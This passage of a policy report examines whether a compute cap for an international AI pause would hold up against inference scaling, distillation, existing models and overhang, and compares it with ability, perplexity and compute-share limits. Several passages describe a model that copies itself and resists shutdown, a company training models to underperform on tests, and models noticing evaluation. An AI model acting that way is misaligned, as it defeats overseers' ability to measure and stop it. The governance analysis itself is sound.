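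There is less evidence for 2026 because the leading developers don't publish how they divide compute between pre-training and post-training. In January, Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that major gains were coming from more reinforcement learning and that the labs were concentrating on it. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding company Cursor disclosed that it had used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model. The article concludes that post-training now takes more compute than pre-training at the frontier labs generally, but a single specialised coding model is weak evidence for that.

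People also disagree about how much further this can go. On a mathematics test in OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord calculates that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the benefit of 100 times as much inference. This was worthwhile while reinforcement learning used little compute. Once it uses as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

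Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's ratio depends on a few points read off OpenAI's charts, and that better algorithms can change it. In one small-scale comparison, a newer reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one. Ord was also pessimistic partly because he believed pre-training had stalled, but OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen quickly since February 2026. Developers now seem to be gaining from both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

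### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and teams of agents

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential scaling, where the model extends one line of reasoning, from parallel scaling, where it makes several independent attempts. In both cases, accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points until the gains level off.

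Repeated attempts are the easier case to calculate. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 2% of tries has about an 87% chance of finding a correct answer within 100 tries. This helps only if someone can tell which answer is correct. A program can check a mathematical proof or run a piece of code, but picking the best of 100 business plans is much harder. Developers can also take the most common answer, which works when the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake.

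Teams of agents combine both kinds of scaling. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and keeps a record of what it has done. Several copies can work on parts of a project at once, each reasoning at length, while others check the results. The compute used grows with the number of copies and the time they work. According to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for this kind of inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

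### Exchanging training compute for inference

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI studied five techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique could reduce one kind of compute about tenfold. Cutting training compute tenfold would require 10 to 100 times as much inference compute per task. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that the tradeoff works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that range, additional inference compute has diminishing returns.

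Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, turns this into a formula:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

With 10,000 times the usual inference compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP gains 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude in effective training compute. It would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's training compute. The table also shows a less favourable rate of 0.5, at which cutting training compute tenfold requires a hundredfold increase in inference compute for the same performance.

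| Inference per task | Equivalent training compute at 0.7 (FLOP) | At 0.5 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 times | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 times | 6 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

Newer measurements support the exchange rate but cast doubt on the table's bottom rows. Ruiloba Portilla compared the best models at different levels of training compute. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 14 times as many tokens is closer to 1.2. Both figures are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

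In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off once models had used enough tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. This suggests that extra inference can make up for a modest shortage of training compute but not an unlimited one. But the point at which extra tokens stop helping has generally risen over time. OpenAI's o3 used up to 10,000 times as much compute on a test as its small predecessor o1-mini.

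The trade-off between training compute and inference compute also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20B. The larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. Larger models had the advantage mostly on harder tests, where a dangerous ability would be more likely to show up. These results come from single runs, mostly on science, mathematics and programming. They leave out repeated attempts and filtering, so they probably understate what a determined user could achieve.

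### Whether the extra inference serves users or trains a new model

Ord argues that inference scaling affects governance very differently depending on where developers use it. If they use it to serve customers, a model that needs 100 times as much inference per task can handle only 1% as many tasks at release on the same chips. The first human-level systems might cost more than human workers. Researchers could then study those systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before the systems changed the economy.

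Heavy inference would also make stolen or openly released weights less useful to someone who wanted to run the model at scale. In the later version of the argument, Ord adds an exception for people who want only a few answers, such as how to obtain a biological weapon. They can use a lot of computation on each question, so they could do harm with more models.

This scenario is awkward for any rule based on training compute, because such rules are meant to identify dangerous models, not dangerous ways of using them. Ord first wrote that inference scaling threatened to make the approach unworkable. Seven months later, Ord wrote that it complicates the approach but that governments needn't abandon thresholds, because models trained with more compute also benefit from longer reasoning. One possible fix is to add a lower threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, for models post-trained to use large amounts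 of inference compute. Ord accepts that this would make the rules less clear.

In the other scenario, developers feed the results of heavy inference back into training. The AI company DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its neural network started with no information about the game beyond the rules. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced better moves than the network could choose by itself. DeepMind then trained the network to predict those moves and repeated the process with the improved network.

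Within 72 hours of training, the program won 100 games to zero against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search it reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Training had given the network much of the playing strength that previously required heavy computation during play.

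A developer could try the same with a language model by letting it reason at length, training it to give the resulting answers more directly, and repeating the process. Ord calls this a plausible route to rapid self-improvement but lists many ways it could fail, including that each round might need a larger model. As of October 2025, Ord knew of no lab that had made it work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are improving, since inference is getting cheaper and developers increasingly train small models on a great deal of data. This evidence is circumstantial, because developers would also do this to serve customers more cheaply.

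A compute cap works better in this second scenario. Every round includes training, which inspectors can count, and if the rules also count the compute used to generate outputs, a long series of rounds will reach the cap. In practice, it is difficult to tell which inference belongs to a training run. Slow connections between chips could confine a data centre to inference, as Scher and colleagues note, but a developer could still generate outputs there and use them for training elsewhere.

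### The case that a pause would miss the main gains

Critics argue that a pause designed for a time of ever larger pre-training runs would restrict the wrong stage of development. Longer inference and better tools improve a model's abilities after training, and Ansari adds that compression lets capable models run on consumer hardware. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10²⁴ in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. The public could also keep improving existing models in these ways throughout a pause.

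The objection is strong against a cap on pre-training alone. Open-weight reasoning models have improved roughly half as fast as the open-weight frontier with no change in pre-training loss. But most of the proposed caps cover training in general, and MIRI's explicitly includes reinforcement learning. They don't cover the part of the gain that needs no further training.

Inference scaling may account for less of the progress than the growth in token use suggests. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model uses more tokens on a week's work than on an hour's, just as a person takes more time. If the model's cost stays at the same fraction of the human cost, it has become able to do larger tasks without spending more relative to their size. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though it illustrates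 the idea with invented data. If that is right, much of the progress came from training better models, which a cap could restrain.

MIRI's answer to gains from post-training is its separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. At 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on it, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would reach the limit after

10²³ / (8 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹¹ tokens

or 34 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, if the developer trains on all of them. This is about a thousandth of the compute that Ord estimates for Grok 4's post-training.

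The poor returns on reinforcement learning reduce the effect of MIRI's limit. By Ord's ratio, a developer can make up for a thousandfold cut in reinforcement learning with about 32 times as much inference. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have exceeded the limit sevenfold, and making up for a cut to the limit would take less than three times as much inference. The limit would matter more for tasks that a model can't do without further training. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning can make such tasks possible when no amount of inference would have been enough. MIRI's limit would therefore delay new abilities more than those that existing models nearly have.

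### How many chips heavy inference needs

Barnett suggests that heavy inference may need large clusters that inspectors already watch, but whether it does depends on how many tasks people want the model to do.

If the same model, with 37 billion active parameters, normally answers a question in 1,000 tokens, ten thousand times as much inference would take 10 million tokens, or 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Chips generate text inefficiently because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so this estimate assumes that they reach 10% of their peak 16-bit speed. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored, could generate these tokens in about eight minutes if the work were split into many parallel attempts. A service that handled a million such questions a day would need about 87,000 H100s.

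Heavy inference would therefore be easy to find if it served the public, but not if it were spent on one important question. Inference for AI research falls somewhere in between. At the same efficiency, 16 H100s could run about 400 copies of the model, each producing 50 tokens a second. A larger model would allow fewer copies, and even 400 copies would be of little use if the model were not good enough at research. But a hidden team of agents might not need a large data centre.

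The number of chips needed will also fall. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability drops roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million with a newer model that December. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a set of benchmarks falls by a median of 73-fold a year, or 27-fold with a different averaging method and one outlying group removed.

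If the number of chips a task needs fell as fast as Epoch AI estimates its cost does, a task that takes 1,000 H100s today would need only 16 in about two to two and a half years. A pause should slow this, because part of the saving comes from new models and better chips. MIRI would also restrict research into better inference methods, according to the commentary on its draft. The draft's own examples cover only training methods and hardware, though, and its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting. Negotiators would need to settle whether someone may publish a better way to organise a team of agents.

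### When inference itself needs monitoring

Scher and colleagues accept that governments would have to control inference too if existing models were already dangerous. In August 2025, they judged that existing models didn't "obviously seem capable enough" to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They also warned that inference scaling might make their proposed agreement inadequate if governments waited.

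Their judgement looks out of date. As of late 2026, models do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, and Davidson estimates that this extra labour has made the research about twice as fast. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling the speed of research with the same compute takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If models multiplied a secret project's labour by the same amount, 30 people could do the work of about 100. This would weaken MIRI's plan to enforce its research restrictions by tracking a few hundred key people.

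The estimate comes from companies with far more compute for experiments and inference than a secret project would have. Helping researchers is also different from replacing them. In 2026, Barnett still assumed that people could safely keep using existing systems. But Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that can substantially aid the development of another, and a model that helps double the speed of research seems to meet it. A pause that began now would therefore need to monitor inference on the strongest models from the first day.

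Barnett describes two ways to do it. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research or the design of biological weapons, or check that chips run only models from an approved list. Looking for forbidden work would let people keep the best models, but improving a training program can look much like other programming. This approach would also require someone to examine what users ask, which intrudes on privacy much more than counting the operations in a training run.

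The tools for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference are only partly ready. Ansari reviewed twenty and found that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen, but that readiness assumes a cooperative provider. None was adequate against a capable state running the models itself, which is the case that matters most for an agreement between the United States and China. The ratings don't cover people running open models on their own hardware, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards that developers build into a model.

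An approved list would be easier to enforce in declared data centres, especially while the companies that made the strongest models keep their weights private. Governments would also have to monitor small clusters if these could run a forbidden model. The list could also restrict public use of existing models. MIRI's agreement would let people keep using every model that existed when it began, but if the best of those models can do AI research, governments would have to withdraw them from general use or supervise what people do with them.

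## Distillation and models that already exist

A model's abilities can remain in other models after it is withdrawn from use. Anyone who has collected enough of its outputs can use them to train another model, called the student, to imitate the original, called the teacher. This technique is known as distillation. It is a problem for a compute cap because training the student can take very little compute, even if training the teacher took far more than the cap allows.

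To distil one model (the teacher) into another (the student), a developer gives the teacher a large set of problems, records its answers, throws out the bad ones, and fine-tunes the student to predict the rest one token at a time. If the teacher is a reasoning model, the answers include its intermediate steps, so the student learns the method as well as the result. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carries more information than the sampled token alone.

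Training the student takes less compute because it uses only the teacher's successful lines of reasoning. Finding those through reinforcement learning takes many failed attempts.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released six student models along with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. It built them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 open-weight models, which ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. According to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned the student models on about 800,000 curated examples.

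If the examples average 5,000 tokens and the training passes over them twice, the 32-billion-parameter student learns from 8 billion tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is less than 1/2,000 of the teacher's training compute. Most of the student's compute went into its base model, which Alibaba had pre-trained on about 18 trillion tokens.

The scores below are from *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, with 30 questions a year.

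| Model | Compute for the base model (FLOP) | Compute for distillation (FLOP) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | — | 79.8% |
| 32B student | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 72.6% |
| Same 32B base, reinforcement learning without a teacher | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | — | 47.0% |
| 7B student | 8 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁰ | 55.5% |

The two 32B models started from the same base, so the 26-point gap is a fairly direct measure of what the teacher added. This is only one comparison, though, and a better reinforcement learning recipe might have narrowed the gap. The 7B student also beat QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model more than four times its size.

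Some of the 2024 questions may have been in the training data, so later exams are a fairer test. *LOCKS* (2026), a paper on generating long outputs more efficiently, reports that the 32B student scored 53.3% on the 2026 exam. The exam has only 30 questions, so that figure could easily be ten points off. In *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026), the 8B student averaged about 34% on the 2025 exam, compared with 50.4% on the 2024 one. The students are weaker than their original scores suggest, but they did learn to solve new problems.

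A developer may need far fewer than 800,000 examples. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared DeepSeek's students with Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on s1K, a set of 1,000 worked solutions that also came from a stronger model. At 32 billion parameters, both scored about 60% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but DeepSeek's student scored 83% on AIME and the s1K model 37%. The small set helped smaller models much less. At 7 billion parameters, the s1K model scored 17% on GPQA and DeepSeek's student 52%. Fine-tuning a 32B model on 1,000 long examples takes roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, or seven hours on one H100.

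Developers can also distil a model without having its weights, by querying it through its maker's service. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing this with Claude. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, attributes much of China's recent progress to distilling American models and using American algorithms. It doesn't estimate how much came from each.

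### Whether to count the teacher's compute

Scher and colleagues' proposed definition of a training run covers only the process that sets the student's own parameters. Casper and colleagues would also count the compute used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest making reporting thresholds ten times lower for students. The table applies these three rules to two of DeepSeek's students under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

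| What counts | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation only, if the base model predates the pause | 3 × 10²⁰, allowed | 1.5 × 10²¹, allowed |
| Distillation and the base model | 8 × 10²³, allowed | 3.5 × 10²⁴, forbidden |
| Distillation, the base model and the teacher | 4.8 × 10²⁴, forbidden | 7.5 × 10²⁴, forbidden |
| Distillation and the base model, with a cap of 10²³ | 8 × 10²³, forbidden | 3.5 × 10²⁴, forbidden |

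Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total better reflects where the student's ability came from. But if the teacher took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, every student is over the cap before its own training begins, so the rule would ban training on that teacher's outputs for any purpose. It would apply to a hospital that used DeepSeek-R1 to label 5,000 medical records and then trained a small program on those labels to sort the rest.

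The tenfold reduction is a compromise, but the saving it assumes is very uncertain. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best student models needed 60% less compute than models trained without a teacher. In another example, a student needed a fiftieth of its teacher's compute. They base the figure of ten partly on the reduction in parameters, which isn't the same as the reduction in compute.

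Inspectors can apply the student-only rule by counting operations, as they would for any other run. To add the teacher's compute, they would have to know which model wrote the training data, and the text itself doesn't reliably show that. They would have a reasonable chance of finding out for runs above 10²² FLOP, because developers would have to show them all the data and use only approved ways of generating it. Inspectors could demand records of where the data came from, or give the declared teacher some of the same problems and compare its answers with those in the data.

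DeepSeek's distillation runs, except perhaps the largest, probably each used less than 10²² FLOP, and the draft agreement doesn't require developers to report runs that small. A developer wouldn't need a declared data centre either. At 8 bits per parameter, R1 takes up about 670 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of the 16 H100s that anyone could keep unmonitored. At 10% of their peak speed, those chips could generate 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens in a little over two days, and at 40% they could train the 32B student in under three days. Existing laws rely on developers' own figures, so, as Ansari notes, they don't solve this problem either.

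The company that runs a closed model can notice distillation more easily, because it can see which accounts are requesting huge numbers of worked solutions. Scher and colleagues mention that governments could bar countries outside the agreement from using such services. The AI Futures Project would have American companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, so that a company whose own research compute is restricted can't have another firm generate the data. Auditors inside the companies and whistleblowers would help enforce this.

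Pistillo and Villalobos also warn that a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it secret and release only the student. Under a cap, training that teacher would be illegal, but the student could look like the product of a small, lawful run. Inspectors who found a surprisingly capable student would have reason to look for a hidden cluster as well as a forbidden training method.

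### Models from before the pause

Many models would already be available as teachers when a pause began. Scher and colleagues' count of 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP is from mid-2025, and the number must be considerably higher now. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had identified 33 by about August 2025, a rise of 65% in eight months. If the number of models above 10²⁴ FLOP kept growing at that rate, it would reach 140 to 270 by December 2026. This extrapolation is rough, since the two groups may not have grown equally fast.

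Many of these models have open weights, including Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. The base models of DeepSeek's three largest students also have open weights, and training them took between 1.5 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. A ban on possession, as in Miotti's treaty, might make companies stop offering these models but would have little effect on private copies. MIRI's limit on post-training would still permit distillation runs of the size DeepSeek used.

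Closed models are easier to control because their makers can restrict who uses them and for what, but only until the makers publish the weights. The draft's limits on training wouldn't prevent a company from doing this after the pause began. The public would then have a stronger model to use and to distill from, without anyone having done a new training run. Governments could prevent this by forbidding new releases of weights for models above the cap.

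Letting existing models stay in use also gives companies a reason to finish their largest runs before the deadline. A treaty that took a year to come into force might speed up training before it did. Negotiators could reduce this incentive by allowing only models that existed on an earlier date, such as the day the talks were announced, but they would then need a way to establish when each model was trained.

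### Whether students can surpass their teachers

Pause advocates can reply that distillation needs a teacher model, and a cap stops anyone from training a stronger one. Distillation would then spread the abilities of existing models without doing much to extend them. The AI Futures Project similarly argues for slowing American development even if China doesn't agree to slow its own, because Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distil.

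The group estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted. At its present pace, China would cover that distance in four to eight months, so the estimate implies that losing access to new American models and methods would slow China to between a third and two-thirds of its present pace. After catching up, China could go further unless it had a cap too.

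The results for DeepSeek's student models fit the advocates' argument. None of them matched R1 on AIME 2024, and the 70B student scored 70.0%, slightly below the 32B one. On GPQA, R1 scored 71.5%, about 12 points more than the 32B student in the later comparison.

A student can do better than its teacher if the developer selects the teacher's best answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 71.0% on AIME 2024 with one answer per question. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised its score to 86.7%. A student that learned to give those most common answers directly would score higher than its teacher does with one answer per question.

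DeepSeek used a related method to make R1. The company had a partly trained version generate many answers, kept the good ones, retrained the base model on them and then applied more reinforcement learning. R1 scored nearly nine points higher than R1-Zero. It's unclear how much selecting the answers contributed, because DeepSeek also used examples that people had edited and other data from DeepSeek-V3.

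Student models can also keep learning by trial and error after imitating a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos cite research on "reincarnated" agents, which reuse what an earlier agent learned. These agents surpassed the earlier one with a half to a fifth of the compute needed to train from scratch. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, so it may not transfer to work that is hard to grade.

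Both methods would remain possible during a pause. Generating 64 answers to each of 800,000 problems with a model like R1 would take 16 H100s about 140 days, and a developer could finish much sooner by using fewer problems. MIRI's limit on post-training would prevent very long reinforcement learning runs, but several rounds of selection and fine-tuning could stay under it. The advocates' reply is therefore right about plain imitation but too optimistic about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Open models would probably catch up with the best closed models in those subjects and might slowly pass them.

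### If a dangerous model already exists

A cap on training compute doesn't stop the owner of a model trained before the cap from using it, even if governments later decide that the model is too dangerous, because running it requires no further training.

If only the developer has the weights, Barnett would at a minimum have inspectors monitor all the developer's inference and watch for anyone removing a copy. Even a tamper-proof record of the original training wouldn't rule out other copies, because someone could have reconstructed the weights from physical traces the chips give off. If the developer has shared the weights with a small group, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further, but would have great difficulty proving they had done so. Barnett considers a public release almost impossible to reverse.

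Distillation makes the search harder. The 4 billion tokens of answers in the DeepSeek example would take up about 16 gigabytes as plain text, which is a small fraction of the size of a large model's weights and would fit on a phone. A 32B student fits on a single H100, so even a much lower limit on unmonitored clusters wouldn't stop people from running it. Inspectors couldn't recognise a student by comparing its weights with the teacher's. They would have to test whether it had learned the dangerous ability or only some harmless ones.

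Barnett's worst case is a dangerous model that can obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even those might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

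## Other limits a pause could use

A compute cap doesn't stop anyone from running a dangerous model that already exists, and it becomes weaker as training methods improve. Other limits might address one or both problems. A pause could restrict how capable a model is, how well it predicts text, the share of a company's chips used to improve models, or how quickly a determined team could build something dangerous. A company could also pause under its own rules.

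Comparing these limits with a compute cap requires asking whether inspectors can check compliance before any harm occurs, how easily a developer can get around the limits, whether they cover better methods, and what builds up unused while they are in force. The unused stock, or overhang, comes first here because a well-known argument against every kind of pause depends on it.

### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused chips, methods or finished models that builds up under a limit. If the limit ends suddenly, because governments lift it or somebody breaks it, developers can use the whole stock at once. AI then improves in one jump instead of gradually.

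MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would create a large overhang on its first day, since companies already own enough chips for runs about a thousand times that size. Better hardware would then enlarge the overhang. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, calculates that the computing speed a dollar buys on graphics chips would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty if it kept doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. If MIRI's cap were lifted after ten years, a company with today's budget could therefore start a run about 16,000 times as large as the cap had allowed.

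Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from jumps like this. Safety researchers learn by trying a method on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, they can repeat this with each one, with help from models they have already tested. After a big jump, they might get only one attempt. Lifting the pause in stages would help, but the computing power developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause, and Belrose doubts politicians would stick to a careful schedule.

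PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* calls an overhang a serious concern, though it also points to arguments that one is unlikely. It proposes extending the pause to relevant hardware improvements and keeping it in place until people know how to build safe AI. A jump in capabilities would matter much less if developers could control the resulting models.

That reply assumes the pause ends on purpose, but Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers one that collapses. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown, and the "dry tinder" is whatever could feed an intelligence explosion, a rapid loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. Over a long slowdown, the potential explosion could become faster, and more companies and countries would have the chips and software to start one. A single secret project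 might reach superintelligence within a week. Governments that feared this would be tempted to start an explosion first, and if the deal collapsed, the race would be more dangerous than if nobody had slowed down. Forethought adds that this is a small drawback for anyone who already expects an AI takeover without a deal.

Unused improvements in training methods can accumulate even more than unused chips. If methods improve threefold a year, training becomes about 59,000 times as efficient in ten years. Under a fixed cap, developers use each improvement as it comes, so the best legal model gets better and mainly the chips go unused. If governments keep lowering the cap to hold ability constant, the improvements in methods also go unused, and the eventual jump is larger by the same factor. Under a falling cap, limits on research therefore let governments lower the cap more slowly and also keep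 the overhang small.

OpenAI may already have had a small overhang of its own, if gw is right that its quick series of larger runs in 2026 used chips it had accumulated earlier.

None of this proves that racing ahead is safer. The page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that progress might not stay gradual even without a pause. Its example is the change from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence, which was continuous but left other animals no time to adapt. It also suggests that the first AI to discover much better algorithms and chips might need a large share of the world's computing power, and that there could be a thousand smarter ones soon afterwards. Larsen and colleagues also point out that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay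 did good. Belrose's objection is therefore strongest against a long pause that is likely to break down, particularly one that does not restrict chip production and research.

### Measured ability

The most direct rule would forbid any model that scores above a set level, for example on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such a rule covers every source of improvement, including reinforcement learning and better data. It can also cover longer reasoning if it specifies how much computation the model may use on each question.

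A limit on model capabilities is hard to apply before training, MIRI argues, because nobody can measure the ability of a model that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could test partly trained models and stop a run as it approached the limit, but a developer with a hidden cluster wouldn't submit its models for testing.

The AI Futures Project would measure models' abilities mostly to track how fast AI is improving. The government would test companies' internal models, partly on private benchmarks that nobody could train on. If scores rose too quickly, the government would tighten the limits on how companies use their chips.

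A company that wanted to avoid tighter limits might train its models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks, which should bring out a hidden skill, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of such training. Detection may get harder. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them and the main current auditing methods to become less effective.

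A strict ability limit leaves the broadest overhang, because companies can't use their spare chips or better methods to build a stronger model. They would still have a reason to look for better methods, which would make a model of the permitted ability cheaper.

Ability is also only a stand-in for danger. The AI Futures Project's ideal rule would limit risk itself, as estimated by several independent assessors with an employee's level of access to each company. Its example is a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would together run a risk of

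1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

The group accepts that this is enormous. It expects even 1% to be hard to achieve, and the assessments would be subjective enough that companies could pressure the assessors. A rule like this could replace a pause once assessors had earned some trust, but it would be a poor way to enforce a pause.

### Pre-training perplexity

A limit on pre-training loss would fall somewhere between a compute cap and an ability limit. Pachocki floated the idea in November 2026 in terms of perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure, on average, as someone guessing between ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is related to loss by

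perplexity = eˡᵒˢˢ

GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's code corresponds to a perplexity of 2.5. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss. At OpenAI's recent pace, its loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they had to achieve before crossing it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's example of such an achievement, a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Unlike most compute caps, this scheme sets out from the start what would allow development to continue.

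A developer can measure loss throughout pre-training and stop when it reaches the limit, and an inspector can repeat the measurement with a copy of the partly trained model and some text that wasn't in its training data. Loss also falls when a developer finds better data or a better model design, and a FLOP count doesn't reflect those improvements. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

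The largest gap in a limit on loss is that it doesn't account for what happens after pre-training. A falling limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply to Pachocki.

Larsen and colleagues think existing pre-trained models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then help build smarter AI without anyone crossing the perplexity limit. Kaplan also worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

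A developer could also give a capable model a misleadingly high loss. If the model gives even one correct token a probability of zero, its average loss becomes infinite. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, above any limit. Auditors would catch that at once, but to catch subtler cases they would need to read the training code and data, and sometimes train the model a little further to see what it can do. Some changes would be hard to classify. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at a time, which would make its score difficult to compare.

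Even honest scores from two companies may not be comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If one company splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, its total loss is 760. A company that splits the same passage into 1,200 tokens and predicts it equally well has the same total loss, but an average of about 0.63. A rule against losses below 0.68 would prohibit the second company's model and allow the first's, although neither model is better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could also build a shared test set fairly easily.

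Choosing the right loss is no easier than choosing the right number of FLOP. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

A perplexity limit would leave chips and pre-training methods unused, but the overhang would be a little smaller than under an ability limit because post-training could continue. Lorica reports that Anthropic also expects labs to spend the time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm, and they would support it much more strongly if it came with limits on pre-training research.

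### The share of compute spent on improving models

A pause could instead limit how much of its computing power a company spends on making AI more capable, while allowing it to continue training models. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* and describe how a company could account for its chips. The company would log every job, including its chip-hours, who ran it and whether its results feed into training. AI systems and staff would convert usage of different chips into a common unit, then sort the jobs by whether they improve AI's abilities. An independent auditor would check the totals before the company published them.

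In their illustration, a company spends 64% of its compute on improving abilities, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research. A limit would move most of the 64% to serving customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

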